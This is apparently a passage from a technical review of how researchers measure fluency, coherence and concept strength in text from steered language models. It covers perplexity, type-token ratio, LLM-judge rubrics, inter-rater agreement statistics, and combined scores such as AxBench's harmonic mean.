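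Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, compared perplexity and distinct-2 on summaries written by steered models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, distinct-2 over words was more sensitive than perplexity at moderate steering strengths. At high strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. At lower strengths, they invented facts that suited it, such as happy events that weren't in the article. A summary with an invented event can still be fluent and varied, so neither perplexity nor distinct-2 would detect the invention.

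A model can also repeat itself across replies. Macocco and colleagues measure this with *generation similarity*. They use Sentence-BERT, a program that turns each reply into a vector so that replies with similar meanings get similar vectors, and then average the cosine similarity between the vectors over all pairs of replies. The result is high when a model answers every prompt similarly, even in different words. But replies steered towards carrots should resemble one another more than unsteered replies do, so a rise in generation similarity isn't necessarily a sign of damage.

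### How well the measures match judged fluency

In June 2026, Macocco and colleagues published the most direct test of these measures on steered text. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version. They tried to bring 60 concepts into the models' writing. These were ten categories, such as vegetables and clothes, and five members of each, such as carrot and sock.

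They compared five methods. The simplest was a prompt such as "You are an expert of" followed by the concept. Another was light fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept. The other three steered the model: the average-difference vector of Panickssery and colleagues, a vector taken from a trained classifier, and Linear AcT, which transforms activations so that their distribution resembles the one produced by text about the concept.

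They generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens for every combination of model, method and concept, using generic prompts such as "Describe a place". An LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored the text from 0 to 2 for fluency, presence of the concept and following the instruction. Eight model versions and six conditions (the five methods and no intervention) gave 48 averages per measure. The table shows the rank correlations between the text measures and the judge's scores. A value of 1 means two measures put the 48 cases in the same order, and 0 means one measure doesn't tend to rise or fall with the other.

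| Measure calculated from the text | Judge's score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Fluency | 0 |
| Type-token ratio | Fluency | 0.81 |
| Similarity between reply and concept name | Presence of the concept | 0.97 |
| Similarity between reply and prompt | Following the instruction | 0.83 |
| Share of replies that a classifier rates non-toxic | Absence of toxicity | 0.96 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment in which the same methods had to make toxic text less toxic.

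These correlations depend on the judge's accuracy, so the researchers rated 1,200 continuations themselves without knowing which method had produced them. They measured their agreement with the judge using linear kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when raters agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.78 for presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. On a shared set of 30 continuations, the human raters agreed with one another at 0.82. For fluency, the judge and the human gave the same score in 1,004 of 1,188 cases and opposite extremes in only 15. Agreement on instructions was weak mainly because the judge gave full marks to some replies that the human raters gave 1, such as a definition of the word "belief" in response to "Explain a belief". On 200 continuations from the toxicity experiment, kappa was 0.86.

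The judged fluency scores are therefore a reasonable reference, but the 0.81 probably overstates how well type-token ratio detects damage from steering. The judge's instructions give repetition as an example of unnatural text, so a measure of repetition was bound to agree with the judge to some degree.

The correlation of 0.81 may also partly reflect differences between the instruction-tuned and base models, which each supply half of the 48 averages. Steering barely worked on the instruction-tuned models, which stayed close to the maximum fluency score. They also tended to write shorter replies with a more varied vocabulary, which raises the type-token ratio. In the base models, effective steering clearly reduced fluency. A correlation over averages also doesn't show that the ratio can identify individual broken replies.

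Perplexity may still contain information about fluency even though its rank correlation is zero. A rank correlation measures only how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other increases. If bad text can have either very low or very high perplexity, the two tendencies can cancel out.

### Why loops score low and vivid prose scores high

The longer a loop runs, the better its perplexity, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose the first ten tokens of a loop have an average cross-entropy of 3, a perplexity of about 20. If the model then repeats them nine times, and the scorer gives each repeated token a probability of 0.95, the average cross-entropy of all 100 tokens is only 0.35, and their perplexity is 1.4.

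Good prose often has high perplexity, because perplexity measures how surprising the text is. Macocco and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on sentences about socks and asked it to describe a sound. It produced "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Dozens of words would make sense after "the whisper of a", and "sock" is an unlikely one, so it raises the perplexity even though the surprise is part of what makes the sentence good.

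Four of their printed texts show both effects. OLMo 2 supplied the perplexities, and the type-token ratios are simple counts of the words.

| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", and so on | 4.29 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
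| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Perplexity ranks the loop as the best text and the short question as by far the worst. The type-token ratio correctly ranks the loop last. The final column shows why the correlation of 0.97 should be read with caution. Similarity to the concept name is a good measure of whether the concept is present, but the loop scores higher on it than the two sensible sentences do. A researcher who chose the steering strength by concept similarity alone could therefore pick one that produces loops.

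### A loop within the perplexity limit

This can affect the choice of operating point. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether a steering direction could serve as a hidden watermark that identifies text as machine-written. He counted steered text as usable only if its perplexity was at most 1.15 times the unsteered baseline.

Steering Qwen3 1.7B towards formality made its text more predictable at lower strengths. At strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, measured as fractions of each activation's size, perplexity was 0.90, 0.84 and 0.72 times the baseline, which Pletenev attributes to more generic phrasing. At 0.6, about one completion in ten had collapsed into a loop, such as "singular and singularly singular". The perplexity ratio still seemed acceptable, at 1.15, because it covered all 600 completions and most hadn't collapsed.

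One possible explanation was that the unsteered Qwen model had scored text in its own style too favourably, so Pletenev rescored the completions with Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio was 1.13. Using an outside scorer didn't expose the problem because any competent language model can predict a loop.

A fall in perplexity can also be a departure from normal text, so Pletenev measures distortion in both directions, as the absolute value of the logarithm of the ratio. This is an improvement, but it doesn't solve the problem of loops. The distortion was 0.33 at a strength of 0.4 and only 0.14 at 0.6, so the setting with more collapsed text appeared closer to normal. If perplexity changes smoothly between these strengths, it equals the unsteered baseline at some point between them. Other failures did show up in perplexity. For example, steering with a random direction at a strength of 0.4 raised it to 5,834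 times the baseline.

Pletenev adds a separate rule for repetition, excluding any strength at which more than 5% of completions are empty or have a distinct-4 below 0.5. This rule removed formality steering at 0.6 and one other setting on the same model. Counting bad completions works better here than averaging. If 90% of replies have a type-token ratio of 0.70 and the other 10% are loops with a ratio of 0.10, the average is still 0.64, which might look like a change of style.

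### Where type-token ratio fails

The type-token ratio also has weaknesses. The table compares four invented replies to the earlier prompt, "Suggest one way to spend less on food, and say why it works." The plain answer is "Cook at home on most days of the week. The food in a restaurant costs more than the food in a shop, because the price includes the rent and the staff." The perplexities are assumed, chosen to fit the pattern in the real examples.

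| Reply | Words | Type-token ratio | Distinct-2 | Assumed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 31 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 12 |
| Loop: "Cook at home and cook at home and", and so on | 31 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Word salad: "Home gravel because Tuesday violin", and so on, with no word repeated | 31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3,000 |
| Terse answer: "Cook at home; it costs less." | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40 |

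The two repetition measures detect the loop but give the word salad a perfect score. Perplexity detects the word salad but gives the loop the best score. A strict upper limit on perplexity, such as 30, would also reject the terse answer, even though that answer fully follows the prompt.

None of the measures checks coherence. If "less" becomes "more" in the terse answer, the type-token ratio and distinct-2 stay the same. Perplexity might rise a little, but probably no more than it would for an unusual word choice.

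Length also affects the type-token ratio. The first nine words of the plain answer are all different, so its ratio starts at 1.00, then drops to 0.74 by the end because common words recur in any text. A vector that shortens replies will therefore appear to enrich the vocabulary, and one that lengthens them will appear to cause repetition. Macocco and colleagues checked continuations of 300 tokens and found that the relative changes in their measures were negligible, so length probably doesn't overturn their comparison of methods. When steering changes the length of replies, it is safer to calculate the ratio over successive windows of, say, 50 words and report the lowest value for each reply, which would also detect a loop that begins late. Replies shorter than one window need a separate comparison with unsteered replies of similar length.

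Macocco and colleagues also question whether type-token ratio will work for future steering methods. It worked well in their tests because the methods they tested mostly damaged text by repeating the concept. A method that does subtler damage could leave the ratio unchanged.

### Combined scores

Since perplexity misses loops and repetition counts miss word salad, it is natural to combine them. Cedro and Martens propose the fluency-diversity rate for written explanations of automated decisions:

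$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\text{distinct-2})^2}{\ln(\text{PPL})}$$

A higher score is better. The numerator is low for repetitive text, and the denominator is high for unpredictable text. With the assumed perplexities, the plain answer scores 0.33, the terse answer 0.27, the word salad 0.12 and the loop 0.04. The combined score ranks both acceptable replies above both broken ones, which neither part does alone.

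The square in the numerator keeps a loop's score falling as the loop gets longer. If the scorer predicts the repeated tokens almost perfectly, distinct-2 and ln(PPL) both shrink roughly in proportion to one over the loop's length, so without the square the two effects would cancel and the score would stop falling.

The score still doesn't measure coherence or content. Cedro and Martens wrote a deliberately meaningless explanation with sentences such as "The model made a prediction based on the data". Its distinct-2 is 0.94 and its perplexity is 17.37, which gives a fluency-diversity rate of 0.31. A real explanation, with a distinct-2 of 0.92 and a perplexity of 15.10, also scores 0.31. Steered text that is varied, grammatical and empty would also pass. The score also penalises vivid prose, because every surprising word still raises the denominator.

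They have another measure that comes closer to coherence. It shuffles the sentences of a text and calculates how much the perplexity rises:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

If each sentence builds on the one before, shuffling the sentences should make the text harder to predict. Shuffling raised perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89 (52%) for the real explanation, and by 40% for a plain list of the same factors. Text that repeats one sentence would score zero. The measure needs several sentences, and it didn't always distinguish explanations from lists. On one dataset about criminal reoffending, lists written from a template averaged 0.15, while a method designed to write connected explanations averaged 0.13.

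If a single combined score falls as steering gets stronger, the researcher also can't tell whether the text has become repetitive or random. Plotting perplexity and distinct-2 separately, with a limit on each, gives the same protection and shows which one happened.

### Cross-entropy as steering gets stronger

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory of steering strength makes predictions about a steered model's cross-entropy on ordinary text that the model did not write. They calculate this as the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the text while the steering vector is active. The theory does not predict the cross-entropy of text that the steered model generates.

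In their simplified model, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of each token z, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is a log-odds. It is positive if the token is more probable in contexts that show the concept than in contexts that don't, and negative in the opposite case. For small α, the rise in cross-entropy is

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j \, \text{Var}_j(M)$$

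Here π_j is how often context j occurs, and Var_j(M) is the variance of M over the tokens that may follow it. The formula uses a variance because raising every logit by the same amount wouldn't change the probabilities, so only differences between tokens matter. It has no term proportional to α because the theory assumes that the unsteered model already predicts its training data as well as possible. The loss is therefore at a minimum when α = 0, so its slope there is zero and steering in either direction makes the predictions worse.

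If the average variance is 0.5, for example, α = 0.5 raises the cross-entropy by about 0.06 and α = 1 raises it by 0.25. The model's perplexity on ordinary text then rises by about 6% and 28%, respectively. The formula holds only for α near zero. At very large α, where the prompt no longer matters, cross-entropy levels off at a constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this plateau when they tested real models on a million tokens of web text.

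This quantity and the perplexity of a model's own output can move in opposite directions. A model steered so strongly that a few tokens take most of the probability will predict ordinary text very badly, but it will also repeat those tokens, which makes its output easy for a scorer to predict. Pletenev's results with formality suggest that the two may also diverge under milder steering, since the output became more predictable at strengths where, according to the theory, the model should get worse at predicting ordinary text. A paper that reports "perplexity under steering" therefore has to specify which model scored which text. The 6.6% rise that Raj reported, for instance, was for ordinary text.

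Measuring cross-entropy on ordinary text requires no generated replies, and a model can't improve its score by repeating itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy below a set limit. Their theory doesn't supply that limit, because the curve rises smoothly, with no visible break where replies become incoherent. The plateau can also mislead, because increasing α there barely changes cross-entropy even though the model is already ignoring its prompt. To set the limit, a researcher has to generate replies at several strengths and measure how much cross-entropy has risen when the replies start to become incoherent.

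## Judging coherence with people and language models

Researchers usually use an LLM judge to find the steering strength at which replies become incoherent, and compare its scores with human ratings on a small sample. The scores depend on the rubric, how much of the exchange the judge is given, and how strict the judging model is.

### What the rubrics ask

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reprints a prompt for rating coherence from 0 to 100, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2025 for experiments on steering a model's personality. The judge sees a question and an answer, and rates how coherent the answer is in the context of the question. A score of 0 means that the text makes no sense and isn't valid English, and 50 means that it roughly makes sense but rambles. A score of 100 means that the model has "clearly understood the question" and that the answer contains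 no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. The judge should ignore whether the answer is correct or logical, and must reply with only a number.

Wu and colleagues' fluency prompt for AxBench has a judge rate replies from 0 to 2. The judge sees only the reply and is told to disregard relevance, completeness and coherence with any broader context. Incomprehensible or repetitive text gets 0, text with noticeable errors or awkward phrasing gets 1, and almost perfect text gets 2. Under a separate prompt, the judge also sees the instruction and assesses only whether the reply is related to it in topic.

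*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* also withholds the question from the judge and uses a scale from 0 to 2, but its fluency prompt covers coherence as well. Substantially incoherent or ungrammatical text gets 0, and a reply must be fluent, coherent, grammatical and natural to get 2.

The table gives the scores that a literal reading of each prompt suggests for the running example. A real judge may deviate from them.

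| Reply | 0–100 coherence prompt | AxBench fluency prompt | Cross-modal fluency prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare letter | 100 | Arbitrary | Arbitrary |
| Worded answer | 100, or less if the judge minds the format | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 100, or less if the judge takes refusing for confusion | 2 | 2 |
| Loop | Near 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three prompts distinguish the loop from the two sentences. The bare letter "A" is hard to judge when the question is hidden, because without the options it is neither fluent nor broken. A judge that can't see the question also can't detect that a reply ignores it. Both fluency prompts would give a 2 to the earlier sentence about riding a bicycle, even though it answered a question about food.

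### Penalties for the wrong thing

If the researcher shows the judge the question, the judge may mark down the worded answer in the running example, because the question ends with the instruction to answer with "A" or "B" only. Removing that instruction, as in the classification procedure above, avoids this problem.

Refusals are harder to protect from being marked incoherent, because the 0–100 prompt doesn't mention them. Judges may disagree about whether "I have no use for money" is a sensible or confused thing for a language model to write. Peleg and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by explicitly exempting readable refusals in their gibberish rubric.

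The 0–100 prompt can conflict with the target behaviour. Heyman and Vandeputte used it while steering models towards three traits, including hallucination. Since a perfect score requires an answer without hallucinations, a model that hallucinates as intended can lose coherence points. The prompt also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100, so the judge has to decide whether an invented fact is a hallucination, which lowers the score, or only an error, which doesn't.

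An unpleasant target behaviour may have a similar effect. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) studied ways to keep a model from picking up a bad trait from its training data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. Without a defence, the model scored 93.2 out of 100 for "evil" and 80.3 for coherence. With the strongest prompt-based defence, it scored 1.8 and 98.5. These averages can't show whether the undefended training made the model more confused or the judge penalised its malice. The study's coherence rubric covers whether a reply is well formed and appropriate to its context, and a judge could easily find a malicious answer to an innocent question inappropriate.

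Rubrics can also miss incoherence. The 0–100 prompt tells the judge not to consider whether an answer is logical, so the judge could give 100 to the earlier answer that advised cooking at home because restaurant meals cost less than their ingredients. The same answer would also get a 2 for fluency under AxBench's prompt.

An example from AxBench shows the same gap in steered text. Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences, and asked it to explain natural selection. It wrote "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and praised the participants' enthusiasm. The sentences are grammatical, but they describe natural selection as an event rather than a biological process. The judge gave the reply 2 for fluency and 1 for its relation to the instruction.

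Smaller details of wording matter too. Under a literal reading of the 0–100 prompt, a judge would give a coherent German reply 0 because it isn't valid English. Heyman and Vandeputte changed "valid English" to "a valid language" for a benchmark that included instructions to answer in one of 14 languages. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* adapted AxBench's rubric to accept replies in the prompt's language and to tell the judge that a reply may stop mid-sentence because of the length limit. Without that note, a judge might mark replies down for ordinary cutoffs, and would do so more often if steering made replies longer.

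### Agreement with people

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) checked an LLM judge's fluency scores against human ratings. They steered diffusion language models, which fill in all positions of a text in parallel over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The judge agreed with the human consensus 73% of the time on a five-point scale. (Macocco and colleagues' fluency kappa of 0.62 is on a three-point scale, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.) Most disagreements were in the middle of the scale. Zhou and colleagues find this reassuring because they use the judge mainly to exclude settings with very poor text. The same pattern would be worrying in a study that put its cut-off in the middle.

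Fewer studies have tested coherence itself. *T1-Bench* (2026) had people and an LLM judge rate 60 conversations with unsteered AI agents from 1 to 5. The human raters' Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.687, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The judge's coherence scores had a rank correlation of 0.457 with the average human rating. The two statistics are on different scales, but the human raters agreed too much for the weak correlation to be explained by their having no shared idea of coherence.

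Higher agreement figures in steering papers are often for the target behaviour rather than coherence. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared its judge with people on 432 outputs and found a weighted kappa of 0.87 for whether the concept was present, the only question that figure covers. A judge can be very good at detecting the concept and still fail to distinguish an odd reply from an incoherent one.

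*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) gives some evidence that judges can distinguish such qualities. The researchers steered models towards analogies, and 15 paid raters scored the analogies in 90 outputs without knowing how each output was produced. Their ratings correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy score as with its scores for fluency or following instructions, so the analogy score reflected more than a general impression of good writing. The raters didn't score fluency, so the study can't show whether the judge's fluency score was equally specific.

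People and a language model judge can also rank replies similarly when one scores more strictly than the other. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), 30 paid participants rated 200 steered and unsteered requests for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. Between no steering and the highest steering strength, the average human score rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the judge's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The rank correlation between human and judge scores across requests was 0.80. People and the judge would therefore agree that steering worked, but the average unsteered request would be above a cut-off of 2 on the human scores and below it on the judge's.

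Some statistics are designed not to change with such an offset. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and one postgraduate student on 50 outputs, using a version of the statistic that stays the same if one rater scores everything a point lower. This version is appropriate for ranking steering methods, but it doesn't test whether the two raters would reject the same replies.

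### Agreement between judges

Grant and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects coherence scores. Five judge set-ups scored the same 3,200 replies, 200 from each of 16 experimental conditions. The set-ups used GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-4.1-mini with two different methods of extracting its score. The researchers had fine-tuned the models that wrote the replies rather than steering them during generation.

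If a coherence score below 50 counts as incoherent, the most lenient set-up flagged one reply (0.03%) and the strictest flagged 229 (7.16%). Cohen's kappa for these flags never exceeded 0.364. On a larger set of replies from the "evil" experiments, GPT-4.1-mini flagged 3.83% and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 9.09%. Yet the two models' average coherence scores for each condition correlated at 0.933.

These results are compatible because a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect a correlation, but it can change which replies fall below a cut-off. Suppose one judge gives five replies scores of 95, 80, 64, 58 and 52, and a stricter judge gives each reply 15 points less. Their scores correlate perfectly. But if each judge flags replies that score below 50, the lenient judge flags none and the strict judge flags three, so kappa for their flags is 0.

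Kappa is low in such cases because it compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected from the two flag rates alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

If the judges flag shares p and q of the replies, with p smaller than q, kappa is highest when every reply flagged by the lenient judge is also flagged by the strict one. Its value is then

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{2p(1-q)}{p+q-2pq}$$

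If two judges flag 3.83% and 9.09% of replies, Cohen's kappa between them can be at most 0.57. If one flags 1 reply out of 3,200 and the other flags 229, the maximum is below 0.01, even though they could still agree on 92.9% of the replies because both pass nearly everything. A paper that reports only "93% agreement" on coherence may therefore have used a judge that misses almost all of the broken text.

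Averaging also reduces random error, so an average can be reliable even when the individual scores are not. If a judge's score for a single reply is typically off by 15 points in either direction, the average over 200 replies is typically off by only about 1 point. The correlation will also be higher if the conditions differ widely, because even a crude judge can tell a badly damaged model from an intact one. A correlation of 0.933 across such conditions doesn't guarantee that judges could rank two neighbouring steering strengths.

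### What follows for a fixed cut-off

A score of 50 means different things from different judges, so a rule such as "discard replies below 50" has to specify the judge. Grant and colleagues only compare coherence scores from the same judge, and warn against comparing absolute values across papers.

The way a program calculates the score can make the cut-off even less clear. The program takes the whole numbers among the main judge's 20 most likely next tokens and averages them, weighted by their probabilities. A reply would score 50 if the judge split its probability equally between 0 and 100, or if it put nearly all of it on 50, the rating for a rambling reply.

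The cut-off hardly affected the conclusions in their own experiments. When they recalculated how evil each model was after discarding replies with coherence below 50, 70 or 85, at least 99.9% of the significant differences between conditions kept their direction. The scores for individual conditions did change, by up to 15.0 points with a cut-off of 50 and 43.5 points with a cut-off of 85. The conclusions were stable partly because only a few percent of replies fell below 50. In a steering sweep, a large share of replies can fall near or below the cut-off at high strengths, so the choice of judge could determine which strength appears usable.

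The coherence required of steered models can change which steering method wins a comparison. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until each method reached a set average coherence, then compared how strongly the models showed the target traits. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that varies the strength from token to token scored 96.8 at a coherence of 80, ahead of a constant vector at 89.0. At the higher coherence that prompting alone achieved, the constant vector led by 50.1 to 45.0. A stricter judge would have a similar effect to raising the required coherence, so it could also change which method wins.

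Researchers can adjust for a strict judge by setting the cut-off relative to the unsteered baseline, but they need to account for where the scale starts. Zhou and colleagues required steered text to keep at least half the baseline's fluency score. One of their models averaged only 2.32 without steering, so its cut-off was 1.16. The lowest possible score is 1, so nearly all text would pass. Halving the distance between the baseline and the lowest score would give a cut-off of 1.66.

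A better method is to have people label a sample of outputs as coherent or incoherent and then, for each judge, choose the cut-off that best reproduces those labels. The cut-off might be 75 for a lenient judge and 50 for a strict one. Researchers can then report the main result at several cut-offs around the chosen one.

### Pairwise comparison

Judges can compare two replies instead of giving each an absolute score. For coherence, a judge would see the steered and unsteered replies to the same question, without knowing which is which, and choose the one that makes more sense. A strict judge and a lenient judge may then choose the same reply, because each applies its own standard to both.

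*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* compares outputs in this way for the target concept, and its safeguards would also suit judging coherence. A program shuffles the order of the two outputs, and the judge may answer "Tie". The question also varies at random between the two ends of a concept, such as happier or sadder, so the judge can't succeed by always choosing the output that looks steered. Three people reviewed each of 320 pairs of texts or images, and the judge's agreement with the majority had a kappa of 0.62. That figure covers judgments of the concept, and the study doesn't report a human check of its fluency scores.

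A tie counts as a failure in the concept test, because steering made no visible difference, but in a coherence test it is normally the best result one can expect, because steering did no noticeable harm. Researchers should therefore report wins, losses and ties separately.

People still disagree when they judge texts in pairs. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers each made 200 choices between pairs of texts, judging emotional expression and fluency. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.59. Their preferences broadly matched GPT-4o's, but with smaller margins between methods. The raters had to choose one text even when the two were nearly equal, which probably lowered their agreement.

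Pairwise comparison also can't show how bad a reply is. A slightly awkward reply and one stuck in a loop both lose to a good baseline, and the looping reply might tie with a broken baseline. Pairwise results therefore need a small set of absolute labels as well. If the unsteered reply is a bare letter and the steered one is a full sentence, the judge also needs an instruction to ignore format, or it may prefer one reply for its format alone.

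### Several judges and separate questions

Using several judges helps if they make different errors. The two GPT-4.1-mini set-ups in Grant and colleagues' test gave almost identical averages for the target trait, so a second reading by the same model adds little. Judges from different developers are a better choice. A researcher can take their median score and have a person review the replies they disagree on. But a flaw in a shared rubric affects every judge. If the rubric is unclear about refusals, all the judges may mark them down, and a researcher could mistake their agreement for evidence that the low scores are correct.

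Asking about each quality in a separate call addresses a different source of error. Wu and colleagues first used a single prompt that gave the judge the instruction and the concept and asked for one rating. The judge usually ignored a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction, so they wrote three separate prompts. They also found that judges gave much better ratings when they wrote a short explanation first. The 0–100 prompt forbids an explanation, so it is cheaper to run but leaves no record of why a reply lost points. An explanation could show, for example, that the judge lowered a coherence score because of the missing letter or the refusal.

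Named categories can work better than numbers. When *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* asked its judge to score images from 0 to 2, nearly every image got a 1. The researchers changed the options to "intact", "partly broken" and "broken", and told the judge that "intact" was the normal verdict for a typical image. Similar labels might help with text, where a judge can also default to the middle score.

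### Validation samples with difficult cases

A random sample of replies can miss the cases that matter most for steering. If 2% of all replies are coherent but off format, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. Even if a sample of 100 contains five such replies, a judge can call all five incoherent and still agree with people on 95% of the sample. At a higher steering strength, where half of the replies may be off format, the same judge's ratings would show a collapse in coherence even if the replies were still coherent.

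The sample should therefore include a fixed number of each difficult kind of reply. For the running example, a researcher might collect 30 worded answers, 30 refusals, 30 coherent replies that show the target behaviour very strongly, 30 loops and 30 fluent replies that contradict themselves. The replies should come from several steering strengths, and at least two people should label each one without knowing the strength or seeing the format instruction. The researcher should report agreement separately for each kind, because an average over the whole sample would depend on the chosen mix.

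The results for each kind of reply also show what to fix. If the judge rejects worded answers, the researcher can remove the format instruction from its prompt. If it rejects refusals, the researcher needs to add an exemption to the rubric, and if it accepts self-contradictions, an example of one. After each change, the researcher has to test the judge on new replies, because a rubric revised to fit 150 examples may work only on those examples.

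## Combining target behaviour, task success and coherence

After scoring every steered reply for behaviour, task success and text quality, a researcher still has to choose a steering strength and decide which method works best. Separate scores are rarely enough for either decision, because the target behaviour usually gets stronger as the text gets worse. Most steering papers therefore combine the scores using a harmonic mean, a joint success rate, a coherence threshold or a trade-off curve, and this choice can change which method ranks best on the same replies.

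### The harmonic mean

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues give each reply one overall score, the harmonic mean of the judge's ratings for the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F):

$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, so the overall score, their harmonic mean, also runs from 0 to 2. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. The formula would divide by zero in that case, but the rule matches its limit: as a rating approaches 0, its reciprocal grows without limit and the harmonic mean approaches 0. For example, ratings of 0.01, 2 and 2 would give about 0.03.

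An arithmetic mean would often favour an unsteered model. A fluent, relevant reply that ignores the concept is rated 0 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, which averages 1.33. A steered reply rated 1 on all three averages only 1. The harmonic mean is 0 for the first reply and 1 for the second.

Because the ratings are whole numbers, the overall score can take only five values. It is 0 if any rating is 0, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, depending on how many of the three ratings are 2. A method's average score puts upper and lower bounds on the share of its replies with no zero rating. If the average is 0.5, that share is between 25% (if all such replies scored 2) and 50% (if they all scored 1). The table gives these bounds for the AxBench results, averaged over two Gemma 2 models and two layers in each.

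| Method | Average score | Replies with no zero rating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 27–54% |
| Average-difference vector | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 8–17% |

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations down into many separate features, which researchers can use as steering vectors. Even under the most generous interpretation, three quarters of the replies steered with the average-difference vector failed completely on at least one rating.

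Scores this low also need to be compared with an unsteered baseline. Xenos and colleagues applied the AxBench score to 50 concepts, and three models scored between 0.15 and 0.17 without steering. Some of the concepts, such as punctuation marks and prepositions, presumably appear in any text. For punctuation on Llama 3.1 8B, their own method worked best at a steering strength of zero. They used a different judge from Wu and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but judging by these baselines, a score of 0.165 may be little better than not steering.

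The AxBench score includes neither coherence nor task success as defined here, because of the gaps in its fluency and relevance prompts. A fluent, on-topic answer that contradicts itself can get a perfect score.

Two raters can also agree on the combined score while disagreeing about its parts. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies on the three AxBench scales. For replies steered with the paper's own method, the average combined score was 1.01 from both the people and the LLM judge. But across all methods, the people rated fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did, and the rank correlation between the people's and the judge's fluency ratings for individual replies was 0.19. The matching combined scores are therefore weak evidence that the judge measured fluency well.

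### The order of averaging

A researcher can combine the ratings for each reply and then average over replies, or average each rating over replies and then combine the averages. Suppose method X gets 2 on all three ratings for half its replies, and 0 for the concept and 2 on the other two ratings for the rest. Method Y gets 1 on all three ratings for every reply.

| Summary | Method X | Method Y |
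|---|---|---|
| Combine within each reply, then average | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average each rating, then combine | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Replies with every rating at least 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Replies with every rating equal to 2 | 50% | 0% |

If the harmonic mean is calculated for each reply, X scores 2 on half its replies and 0 on the other half, which averages 1.0. If the ratings are averaged first, X has 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two ratings, and the harmonic mean of these is 1.5. The second score is higher because a concept rating of 0 no longer reduces the whole reply's score to 0.

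Averaging each score across replies before combining them never gives a lower result than combining them reply by reply, because the harmonic mean is concave. The gap is widest when different replies fail in different ways, which is common under steering. Suppose half of a model's replies express the concept in broken text (2, 2 and 0), and the other half are coherent but ignore the concept (0, 2 and 2). Every reply fails, so the reply-by-reply score is 0. But the averages are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, which is higher than any method's score in the AxBench table.

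Wu and colleagues combine the ratings within each reply before averaging. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and explicitly rule out combining the averages. Xenos and colleagues do combine averages for TruthfulQA, multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The reply "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. If a model gave that reply to half the questions and confident falsehoods to the rest, both shares would be 50% and the product would be 25%, although no answer was both truthful and informative.

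This matters less when the shares are high. The best result in their paper is a product of 92.2%, and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative must lie between 92% and 96%. For unsteered Llama 3.1 8B, the product is 51.8%, and that share could be anywhere from 44% to 72%.

### Joint success rates

A joint success rate is the share of replies that meet every requirement. It is easier to interpret than a harmonic mean because it counts replies, and a strong rating on one scale can't make up for a weak one on another. The researcher has to decide what counts as passing on each scale.

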